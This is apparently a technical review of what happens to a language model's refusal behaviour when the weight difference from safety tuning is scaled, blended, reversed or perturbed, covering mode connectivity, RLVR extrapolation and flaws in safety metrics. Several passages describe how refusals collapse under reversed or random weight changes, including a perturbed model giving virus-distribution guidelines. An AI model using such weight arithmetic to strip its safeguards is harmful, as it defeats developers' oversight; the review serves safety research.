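# Safety behaviour when model weights are pushed beyond the fine-tuned point

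## Safety tuning as a displacement of the weights

The behaviour of a large language model depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Safety tuning is the part of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with copies of the weights from before and after safety tuning can subtract the earlier weights from the later ones to get a list of differences, one per weight. They can then multiply the whole list by a half, two or minus one, add it to the earlier weights, and run the resulting model without further training. The arithmetic takes minutes, but it is unclear whether doubling the differences comes close to doubling the safety.

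Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests instead of continuing the text, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer, and then adjust the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

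Both methods hold the model near its start. RLHF typically maximises

reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. DPO builds the same restraint into its loss by comparing the model with a frozen copy of its starting point.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) treats safety tuning as a separate stage after pretraining and instruction tuning. It studies three methods: supervised training on safe answers, DPO, and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of unwanted answers. In commercial practice, developers often mix safety examples into general preference training, and many never publish the intermediate weights. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and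 colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Gemma and Qwen released the final models without the earlier SFT checkpoints, which would be the cleanest baseline for measuring how far the weights moved.

### The line through two models

Write θ_start for the weights before a training stage and θ_tuned for the weights after it. The weight difference is

Δ = θ_tuned − θ_start,

and the straight line through the two models is

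θ(λ) = θ_start + λΔ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the starting model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two (interpolation). Values above 1 move the weights past the tuned model (extrapolation), and values below 0 move them from the starting model in the opposite direction (reversal).

If training moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.46, its entry in Δ is 0.06. At λ = 0.5 the weight is 0.43, at λ = 1.5 it is 0.49, and at λ = −1 it is 0.34. The same λ applies to every weight, so the weights that training moved most also move most when λ changes.

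Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced this practice in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They called Δ a task vector and steered image classifiers and text models by adding, negating and combining such vectors. They chose λ by trying values and keeping the one that did best on held-out data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats their work as seminal. When the training stage was safety tuning, Δ is a safety vector.

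### Different coefficients, different starting points

Papers use different notation for positions on the line, so readers can misplace a result. Zheng and colleagues measure from the tuned model in their ExPO extrapolation method, writing θ_tuned + αΔ. Their α therefore equals λ − 1, and the values they tried, 0.1 to 0.5, correspond to λ from 1.1 to 1.5. At α = 0.5, ExPO puts the example weight at 0.49. Misreading this as λ = 0.5 would put the weight at 0.43, halfway between its starting and tuned values. Jain and colleagues also write α, but their α equals λ.

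*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) uses λ as it is used here. Its main results follow a slightly curved path between the two models (spherical interpolation), with the straight line as a check. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses α in two senses. On the line from a pretrained model to its chat version, α equals λ. In the experiments with random directions, α = 0 is the tuned model, and the direction is noise scaled to the size of each layer and does not involve Δ.

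| Work | Starting model | Tuned model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | pretrained | fine-tuned on one task | λ |
| Jain and colleagues | instruction-tuned | safety-tuned | α = λ |
| Zheng and colleagues | SFT checkpoint | after DPO or RLHF | α = λ − 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | pretrained | released instruction-tuned model | λ |
| Peng and colleagues, line between models | pretrained | chat model | α = λ |

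The papers differ more seriously in where Δ starts than in the letters they use for it. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all alignment-related training after pretraining, so their Δ covers several stages. Jain and colleagues define Δ from an instruction-tuned model, but had to start from the pretrained model for their Llama comparisons. *LSSF* (2026) fine-tunes an aligned model on harmful requests with compliant answers, then subtracts the weights of the fine-tuned copy from those of the aligned model to get its safety vector. That Δ starts from a model trained to do harm, rather than one that has not yet had safety tuning.

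The size of a step also depends on the starting point. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each training stage moved the weights of openly released models, as a fraction of the weights' overall size (their norm). SFT moved Olmo-3-7B by about 0.15. Released DPO stages moved their models by between 0.0001 and 0.001, which is 150 to 1,500 times less. The example weight moved by 0.15 of its value, from 0.40 to 0.46; a DPO stage that moved it by 0.001 of its value would have taken it to about 0.4004. Setting λ = 1.5 therefore shifts the weights by a further 7.5% of their norm for an SFT-sized difference and by at most 0.05% for a DPO-sized one.

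*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports the same ordering for reinforcement learning that follows SFT. The ordering is not a general rule, though. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that the total change from reinforcement learning was close to the change from SFT in variants of Qwen3-14B.

A short displacement can change behaviour greatly. Shiromani compared each update with random changes of the same size and found that DPO updates shifted the model's output probabilities (in KL divergence) roughly 400 to 23,000 times as much, while SFT updates shifted them about five times as much. Extrapolating to λ = 1.5 from a pretrained model is therefore a different experiment from doing so from an SFT checkpoint, and a result from one is weak evidence about the other. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a pretrained model through its SFT version and found that reward scores got worse.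 They attribute this to the content of the SFT stage, which does not train on preferences, rather than its length, but their test cannot separate the two.

### Measuring safety along the line

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, as scored by a judge. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. For their main results, Peng and colleagues gave each model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and counted every reply without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful attack. The judge can also be a model, either a classifier built for the purpose, such as Llama Guard, or a general model given written criteria. *Style Over Substance* (2026) uses separate criteria for whether a reply refuses and whether it is unsafe, and does not count generic information that nobody could act on as unsafe.

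These judges disagree even on ordinary, fluent text. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. They also ran eight judges on identical replies from two Llama models under one attack. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Under a much stronger attack, which removes the model's internal refusal signal, all eight showed success rising by 58 to 91 points. A change of that size along the line of λ is probably real whichever judge is used, but a difference of three points between neighbouring values of λ may come from the judge.

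Large values of λ can produce broken output, which safety measures may score in opposite ways. Peng and colleagues pushed the weights of LLaMA-2-7B-chat along a random direction and asked each version for a tutorial on creating and distributing computer viruses. The unperturbed model refused. At α = −0.25, the model began to give fluent guidelines. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced disconnected words, such as ": I: active, first, first, I cut". A keyword search for refusals would count both the guidelines and the disconnected words as successful attacks. A judge of harm should class the disconnected words as safe. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), for example, instructs its judge model to class a reply as safe if it is "awkward or nonsensical but does not pose any potential harm".

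A wrecked model that outputs gibberish can therefore have an attack success rate close to 100% when success means the absence of refusal keywords, and close to 0% when a judge checks for harmful content. If researchers also count refusals of harmless requests by keyword, they will find none, because gibberish contains no refusal keywords. Under the harm judge, the model would then get the same scores as an ideal assistant.

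Toxicity scores have the same weakness. They come from a classifier that rates how abusive a text is, and Ilharco and colleagues ran one on a thousand outputs from each of several versions of GPT-2 Large. The version with the best result, 0.0% toxic, was one they had trained by gradient ascent to increase its error on toxic text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary prose, was above 10 billion, compared with 16.4 for the pretrained model, and it no longer produced language. The classifier's average score for the same outputs was 0.45, far worse than the pretrained model's 0.06, so the percentage of toxic outputs and the average score ranked the two models in opposite order.

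Keyword lists can also count other text as a refusal. When Peng and colleagues gave the pretrained LLaMA-2 the chat model's prompt format, it repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, and the keyword match counted this as a refusal, making the model look safer than it was. Their broader finding, that refusals collapse once random changes to the weights grow large enough, holds up better than these errors might suggest, because Llama Guard 2 gave a curve of similar shape and perplexity stayed low until the perturbation passed about 0.4. Without a check such as perplexity, a high attack success rate at a large perturbation could mean either that the model gives harmful answers or that it no longer produces coherent text.

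Some measures track the unwanted side effects of safety tuning. One is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that sound dangerous. *The Safety Operator* (2026) plots over-refusal against the attack success rate. Lowering one tends to raise the other; a model that refuses everything, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal is hard to measure automatically. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combines keyword matching with human review because a judge model may itself refuse to read a harmless request that looks harmful. Instruction-following accuracy is easier to check. The IFEval test, which Hu and colleagues use, sets constraints that a program can verify, such as a minimum of 400 words, and a model that outputs gibberish fails most of them.

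Zheng and colleagues chose α using a reward model's scores for answers to general instructions, then tested the result on benchmarks of helpfulness and general ability. A higher reward-model score means that the answers look more like the ones people prefer. It is evidence about extrapolating preference training, but little evidence of whether the model still refuses to help with a virus.

### What the line does not guarantee

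Subtracting the weights of any two models with the same architecture gives a difference Δ, so a "safety direction" in this bare sense always exists. The arithmetic is exact only for the weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* points out that the network is highly nonlinear, so its behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights.

Jain and colleagues hypothesize that if Δ is what makes a model identify and refuse unsafe requests, then raising its coefficient λ from 0 to 1 should change behaviour mainly on those requests, and going beyond 1 should strengthen refusal further. For that to hold, behaviour has to change smoothly between the two models, without sudden jumps or reversals. Linear mode connectivity, the property that loss stays low all along the line between them, would help but isn't sufficient, since a model can predict text well and refuse nothing. The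 trend also has to continue past λ = 1, where training never put the weights and no developer tested them. Finally, Δ has to affect safety and little else, but it includes everything the training stage changed, such as the length, tone and format of answers, and a larger λ amplifies all of these changes.

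## What it means for alignment training to be linear

Calling alignment training "linear" can mean any of three things. The first is linear mode connectivity, which means that loss stays low all along the line. The second is that training moves the weights along a straight path, so that after 200 steps they are about twice as far from the start as after 100, in the same direction. The third is that behaviour changes in proportion to λ. For example, if safety tuning raises the refusal rate from 10% to 60%, then λ = 0.5 should give 35% and λ = 1.5 should give 85%.

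A developer could predictably adjust safety by scaling Δ only if behaviour changed in proportion to the scaling. Most published measurements concern low loss or straight paths, and neither implies that behaviour changes proportionally.

### A model with two weights

A toy model shows why. Let u and v be weights in consecutive layers, so that their effects multiply, and let the model refuse a harmful request with probability

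σ(12uv − 6), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose safety tuning moves u from 0 to 1 and v from 2 to 1, both at a constant rate. The path is then a straight line, with u = λ and v = 2 − λ at position λ.

| λ | u | v | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2% |

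If neither weight affects how the model predicts ordinary text, its loss on such text is the same at every λ. Its loss on the refusal examples (minus the logarithm of the refusal probability) falls from 6.0 to 0.002 between λ = 0 and λ = 1 without rising at any point. The line has low loss and the training path is straight, yet nearly all the refusals appear in the first half of the line, and at λ = 2 the model complies as readily as it did before safety tuning. This requires only that one weight multiply another, which happens throughout a deep network.

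### The loss barrier

To say how far a line departs from low loss, researchers compare the loss at each point with a weighted average of the losses at the ends:

B(λ) = L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ) · L(θ_start) + λ · L(θ_tuned)].

L is the average loss on some test set, and the loss barrier is the largest value of B(λ) for λ between 0 and 1. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) uses this definition and counts two models as linearly mode connected when their losses are comparable and the barrier is close to zero.

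Suppose the starting model has a loss of 1.0, the tuned model has a loss of 0.8, and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.92. The weighted average of the endpoint losses at the midpoint is 0.9, so the excess there is 0.02. The barrier is at least 0.02, and is larger if some other point on the line has a larger excess.

Some papers subtract the plain average of the two end losses at every point. In this example that average is 0.9, so the starting model would show an excess of 0.10 even if loss fell steadily from one end of the line to the other. The two definitions agree when the ends have equal losses. Equal losses are a reasonable assumption for two networks that have learned the same task, but a poor one for a model before and after safety tuning if L measures loss on refusals.

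The choice of test set matters even more. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a reply refuses or complies, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.005, which would look like noise on a plot of the loss barrier, even though the model may have stopped refusing.

### Where low-loss lines come from

Loss usually stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights if the networks shared the early part of their training. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Frankle and colleagues introduced in 2020. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with the data in different random orders. Loss can rise steeply between the finished networks if the copies separate early enough, but this barrier disappears if they separate later, even when the shared training is a small part of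 the whole run. A plausible reason is that early training settles which unit responds to what, and later training refines that arrangement.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment on ResNet-110, an image classifier. The later the copies separated, the lower the average loss on the line between them. The paper also measured curvature, which is how sharply loss rises around a point. When the copies separated late, curvature varied more along the line than loss did. Two points with equal loss can therefore differ in how much a further push would damage them.

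Fine-tuned copies of the same language model share all of their pretraining. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, an early language model, and tested 24 evenly spaced blends of each pair's weights. All the blends performed well when the two copies saw the same data in different orders or trained on separate halves of one dataset. But with adapters, small modules that developers insert into a frozen model and train alone, performance dropped sharply between two sets that began from different random values.

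They also drew a straight line between the weights of models tuned on two datasets for the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Along this line, performance on one dataset fell almost without interruption while performance on the other rose. This gradual change is encouraging for anyone who wants to adjust behaviour by degrees, though it need not be proportional to the distance moved. Models tuned for different tasks had no such connection, even though they shared their pretraining.

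A safety vector connects a model's weights before and after safety training, so the two endpoints share all earlier training. We should therefore expect a low loss barrier between them on ordinary text.

### Networks that trained separately

Networks trained from different random starts usually have a high barrier between them, even if they do the same thing. For example, two networks might each have one input x and two hidden units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. In network A, one unit has incoming and outgoing weights of +1 and the other has −1 for both, so the network returns x. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also returns x. Halfway between A and B, all four weights are zero, so the blend returns 0 for every input. Swapping B's units before blending removes the problem. Researchers call this re-matching or alignment, which is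 unrelated to aligning AI with human intentions.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need more than reordering. Theus and colleagues point out that rotating the vector that passes from layer to layer also leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same, if every layer's weights are rotated to match. They trained such rotations and reorderings to minimise the loss of blended models. Between small image transformers, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.00. Between two six-layer GPT-2-style models, it fell from 4.35 to 0.41, but only to 1.58 when they replaced the rotation with reordering.

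*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) further lowered the barrier between small GPT-2 models, from about 0.4 to about 0.05, by joining them with several straight segments instead of a single line. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found low-loss lines between models that send each input through a few of many sub-networks, after matching the sub-networks of one model to those of the other.

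Li and Shen (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, letting both models adjust towards each other. For two copies of Pythia-1B, an open language model, the barrier (measured against the plain average) fell from 4.60 to 0.23. The worst blend's perplexity fell from about a hundred times that of the end models to about 26% above it. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters, but it was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest differences in data, initialisation or optimisation as possible causes.

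These low barriers are partly a product of the method, since the matching procedure is trained to reduce the loss of the blended models. They show that the weights of separately trained transformers can be rewritten so that loss stays low along the straight line between them. Safety vectors need no such rewriting, and none of this work measured refusals.

### Low loss with changing behaviour

Two studies from 2026 found behaviour that the loss or the models at the ends of a line would not suggest. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) blended 50 re-matched pairs of image classifiers at each of several network widths. The two models in each pair were roughly equal in accuracy, but accuracy rose slightly near each end of the line between them and then dipped towards the middle. About a tenth of the way along, the widest networks in the main comparison gained only 0.18 percentage points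 on average. A random step of the same length gained nothing, so the effect depends on moving towards another trained network.

The departure is larger in image generators. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, joined two diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. The path between them is curved because they moved a few layers at a time and retrained after every small move. They generated 1,000 images from each of 41 models along the path. The training loss stayed about level with that of the end models, but the images in between were generally worse on a standard measure of how closely they resemble real ones. The loss measures how well a model removes noise in a single step, while a finished image depends on many steps. Similarly, a language model's loss averages over single tokens, while a refusal depends on a sequence of them.

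### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

The best evidence for straight training paths comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems, and training raises the probability of answers that pass. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, saved checkpoints during RLVR and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. They measured each fit with R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for.

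In their main run, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, R² clustered near 0.8. The median stayed between 0.73 and 0.87 across a dozen runs with different training data, algorithms and models of up to 32 billion parameters. For SFT it was about 0.4. A weight following a random walk would also average about 0.4, because a random walk usually ends some distance from where it began, so an R² of 0.4 is hardly evidence of a straight path.

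The comparison with SFT is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues say the SFT run used the same base model as the reinforcement learning runs, but their list of runs gives a different one. The SFT run also used different data and a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.000001 for most of the reinforcement learning runs. The paths stayed just as straight when the reinforcement learning runs used a rate ten times higher, but that was still a hundred times lower than the SFT rate. The training method may therefore not be the main reason for the difference.

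Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise. RLVR scores each answer as a whole, so it penalises good steps in failed solutions and rewards poor steps in successful ones. Over many samples these errors cancel, leaving a steady push towards the most common features of successful answers. To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58 at best, then fell as they added more noise. Noise therefore seems to matter, but adding it closed less than half of the gap with RLVR.

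They also checked the model's outputs by freezing a set of solutions that the base model had written and recording the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token. These log-probabilities also followed straight lines, with a median R² of 0.83 in the main run. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while tokens inside routine calculations barely changed. Of the results on straight paths, this one comes closest to proportional behaviour. However, it concerns probabilities on fixed text over training time. When a model writes its own answer, a small change in probability can alter an early word and everything that follows.

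### How far the line could be followed

If training follows a straight line, extrapolation should be able to replace some of it. Wang and colleagues extended the line through the weights at two checkpoints and tested the resulting models on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. When the line was drawn from step 0 to step 300, accuracy peaked near the point corresponding to step 900. This peak is at λ = 3 if the step-300 checkpoint is treated as the tuned model. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slope, which grow with the length of the extrapolation.

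Their remedy was to alternate training with extrapolation. After every 20 real steps, they moved the weights the equivalent of 100 steps along the latest direction. This reached 38% on AIME24 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. The method depends on frequent retraining to correct the weights, and scaling a finished safety vector includes no such correction.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the outputs directly, by running two checkpoints side by side and extending the difference between their token scores. This averaged 46.7% on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 44.8% for ordinary training. They suggest extrapolation avoids damage from the late stages of training. The weights stopped following straight lines near entropy collapse, the point at which a model puts almost all its probability on a few tokens. The researchers could not tell whether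 the collapse caused the bend or came after it.

### One direction for each matrix

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, followed the same kind of training with a method called RELEX, which filters out much of the noise first. It treats each weight matrix separately. It records how far the matrix has moved from its starting values after every training step, writes each displacement as a long row of numbers, and stacks the rows. A singular value decomposition then finds v₁, the single direction that accounts for most of the movement. The distance travelled along v₁ by step t is one number, c_t. RELEX fits the line c_t ≈ at + b and predicts the matrix at a later step T as

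W_T = W_0 + (aT + b) · v₁.

Wei and colleagues call this a rank-1 description because each matrix moves along one direction over time. Multiplying Δ by λ scales the changes in every matrix by the same factor, while RELEX gives each matrix its own rate.

The straight-line fit to c_t had an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.8 that Wang and colleagues reported, because the distance along v₁ sums over a very large number of weights, which cancels much of their individual noise, and leaves out movement in any other direction. The more telling result is that each checkpoint kept nearly all of its gain in mathematics when Wei and colleagues replaced it with its position along v₁.

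RELEX then used the first 75 of 500 training steps to predict the fully trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The predicted model scored 71.6% on MATH, a standard test, against 71.5% for the model trained for all 500 steps. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the scores were 85.6% and 85.5%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, with 100 steps observed, they were 87.4% and 88.5%. Extending a line through two unfiltered checkpoints did somewhat worse, scoring 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2% respectively.

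Predictions beyond the 500 steps of real training were much less reliable. The table gives accuracy on MATH, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After 500 real steps | Steps observed | Predicted for step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | | | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
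| | | | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| | | | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

At long range, more observation helped the smallest and largest models but hurt the mid-sized one. Wei and colleagues conclude that the right amount depends on the model and must be found by testing.

Wei and colleagues also compared the predicted weights with the real ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the predicted displacement had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the real one at step 100 but only 0.35 at step 500 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). By step 500 it was also 2.7 times as long. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the prediction had moved about the right distance in the right direction, but also about two and a half times that distance at right angles to it. Accuracy on MATH was unharmed. The study tested only mathematics,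 so it is unknown whether an error this large would weaken refusals.

### Why a short step is nearly proportional

There is a general reason to expect proportional changes when Δ is small. Over a short enough distance, any smooth curve looks straight. For a model f with input x,

f(θ_start + λΔ; x) ≈ f(θ_start; x) + λ · J(x)Δ,

where J(x) holds the sensitivity of each output to each weight at the starting point. The change in the output is then λ times a fixed amount. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) writes this approximation out for a single weight matrix. It notes that the approximation provably holds throughout fine-tuning in infinitely wide networks trained under certain conditions, and that experiments support it for pretrained language models.

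The error in the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of λ. In the toy model, the refusal score rises by 24λ − 12λ² from its starting value. The quadratic term is 5% of the linear term at λ = 0.1 and half of it at λ = 1, and the two cancel at λ = 2. When Δ is smaller, the approximation stays accurate up to a larger λ. If safety tuning had moved both weights only a hundredth as far, the score would rise by 0.24λ − 0.0012λ², and the quadratic term would still be only 1% of the linear term at λ = 2.

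A layer multiplies its weights by its input, and training changes both, so the output contains a term that grows with the square of training time. Wang and colleagues looked for this term in a real model and found it negligible in the layer they examined. Most of the change in that layer's output came from changes in its input, which had built up from small adjustments in earlier layers.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a given safety vector is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. The size of Δ alone is a poor guide, because even the tiny DPO steps that Shiromani measured changed the outputs far more than random steps of the same length. The penalties in RLHF and DPO limit changes in the outputs but don't directly limit how far the weights move. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their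 original values to make the approximation hold. Ordinary safety tuning doesn't include this penalty, so the approximation isn't guaranteed to hold there.

Even if token scores change in exact proportion to λ, a model can switch abruptly from complying to refusing, because a refusal is a choice between tokens. Suppose a model always picks the opening with the highest score, and "I cannot" trails "Sure" by 2 points in the starting model. If each unit of λ raises "I cannot" by 4 points relative to "Sure", the model complies below λ = 0.5 and refuses above it. Different requests switch at different values of λ, so the refusal rate over a large set can climb smoothly even though the response to each request changes abruptly. The tuned model, at λ = 1, still answers requests that switch at λ = 1.2. A short extrapolation would make it refuse them, along with any harmless requests that switch at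 the same point.

### From mathematics to refusal

The RLVR studies trained models to solve mathematics problems, write code or follow checkable instructions. Neither study included DPO or measured whether the models refused harmful requests. Wang and colleagues leave open whether RLHF follows similarly straight paths. Their explanation gives some reason to doubt that supervised training on safe answers does, because it gives the model a target for every token, much like the SFT run with an R² of about 0.4.

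A straight training path would give a reason to expect a sensible model past λ = 1. If training was still moving in the direction of Δ when it stopped, the model at λ = 1.5 resembles the one that more training would have produced, but if the path had curved, λ = 1.5 may be a point that no amount of training would have reached. Extrapolation doesn't strictly require a straight path, because Δ depends only on the weights at the start and end of training.

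Linear mode connectivity doesn't describe behaviour beyond the tuned model, because the barrier covers only values of λ from 0 to 1. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models trained to write code, therefore treats sensible behaviour between two checkpoints as a preliminary check and behaviour outside them as a separate question. Good results a short way beyond the tuned model also don't guarantee good results further out. With 50 steps observed, the prediction for Qwen3-8B-Base scored 84.7% at ten times that distance but 22.7% at twenty times, far below the model's score before any training.

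## Safety behaviour between the starting and the tuned model

Hu and colleagues blended the pretrained and instruction-tuned weights of two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, at every tenth of the way from pretrained (λ = 0) to tuned (λ = 1). Safety on ToxiGen, a test that uses toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, rose mainly in the last tenth. Gemma's safety score was 43.2 at λ = 0, 43.3 at 0.5, 58.2 at 0.9 and 86.4 at 1. If it had risen in proportion to λ, it would have been 64.8 at 0.5 and 82.1 at 0.9. Qwen's score fell from 60.3 to 58.1 over the first nine tenths, then rose to 82.8.

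The table also includes three other scores. IFEval measures instruction following, and as with ToxiGen, higher is better. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a lower score counts as safer. Calibration error measures misplaced confidence, so lower is better.

| λ | Gemma: ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval | Calibration error | Qwen: ToxiGen | IFEval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
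| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 0.024 | 60.3 | 29.4 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 0.173 | 58.0 | 40.7 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 0.265 | 58.5 | 51.4 | 0.148 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 0.352 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 0.192 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 0.395 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.231 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 0.430 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 0.533 | 82.8 | 71.4 | 0.451 |

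Gemma's instruction following rose much more smoothly than its ToxiGen score, and had almost reached the tuned model's level by λ = 0.9. Hazardous knowledge, measured by WMDP, barely changed, with Gemma scoring between 56.2% and 58.8% and Qwen between 58.4% and 62.5%. Tuning apparently leaves the knowledge in place, and WMDP doesn't measure whether a model would share it with someone who asked for help with a weapon. Blends about midway between the starting and tuned models scored slightly higher on WMDP than either model, probably because they were slightly better at exam questions in general.

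Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that gives its answers 90% probability and gets 40% of them right has an error of 0.5. The tuned Gemma had an error of about that size, also from overconfidence, on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark. At λ = 0.5 the error was half the tuned model's, and accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 42.4% for the pretrained model and 39.8% for the tuned one. Up to λ = 0.9, the error rose nearly in proportion to λ, by 0.035 to 0.055 for each increase of 0.1.

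These gains make a blend near the midpoint attractive, but judging by the ToxiGen scores, it would lose practically all of the safety gain. Hu and colleagues say that no blend is less safe than the public pretrained model, but all of the Qwen blends scored one to three points below that model on ToxiGen.

### What the ToxiGen score measures

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half of them toxic. Some researchers use it to give a model prompts that invite abuse, then run a toxicity classifier on the replies, as in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025). Others show the model a statement and ask whether it is hateful.

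The test that Hu and colleagues call "generative toxicity" seems to have scored how the models classified text, not the replies they wrote. The evaluations were run with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard open-source testing program, and its documentation describes *ToxiGen* as a task of classifying text as hateful or not hateful. The scores also suggest classification. Gemma got exactly 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Four models with different weights are unlikely to write replies with identical toxicity rates, but they would get identical classification scores if each gave the same answer to every question.

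If 43.2% of the test statements are labelled "hateful", a model that always answers "hateful" scores 43.2, and one that always answers "not hateful" scores 56.8. Gemma's blends start at 43.2 and end just above 56.8, while Qwen's all score just above 56.8. Gemma's rise may therefore be a switch from nearly always answering "hateful" to nearly always answering "not hateful", with little ability to distinguish the statements at any point. A model that could distinguish them should reach high accuracy partway through such a switch. No blend that Hu and colleagues tested did, although testing at intervals of 0.1 could miss a narrow range of high accuracy.

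On this reading, only the fully tuned models could do the task. The blends more likely failed to handle the question's format than lacked the ability, since most of Gemma's blends beat the tuned model on MMLU-Pro. In either case, the score measures whether a model recognises hateful text, not whether it refuses to write it.

### Whether the jump comes from the set-up

Hu and colleagues took the prompts and numbers of worked examples for their main benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They don't report these settings for ToxiGen or WMDP, and they don't mention chat templates, the markers that tell a tuned model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. If the tuned model ran with its template and the blends ran without one, the template could account for much of the jump. Merging software also has to copy some files from one of the two parent models, such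 as the template and the list of tokens that end a reply. A blend that gets these files from the pretrained model may behave differently from the tuned model even when their weights are close.

Other scores also jump between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Llama-3.1-8B followed 39.2% of instructions at λ = 0.9 and 73.0% at λ = 1, so more than half of its total gain came in the last tenth. Its calibration error on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.058 at λ = 0 to 0.080 at λ = 0.9, then to 0.320 at λ = 1. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 37.7% at both 0.9 and 1. A change of prompt format could plausibly alter confidence and free-form replies in this way without affecting the choice among fixed answers.

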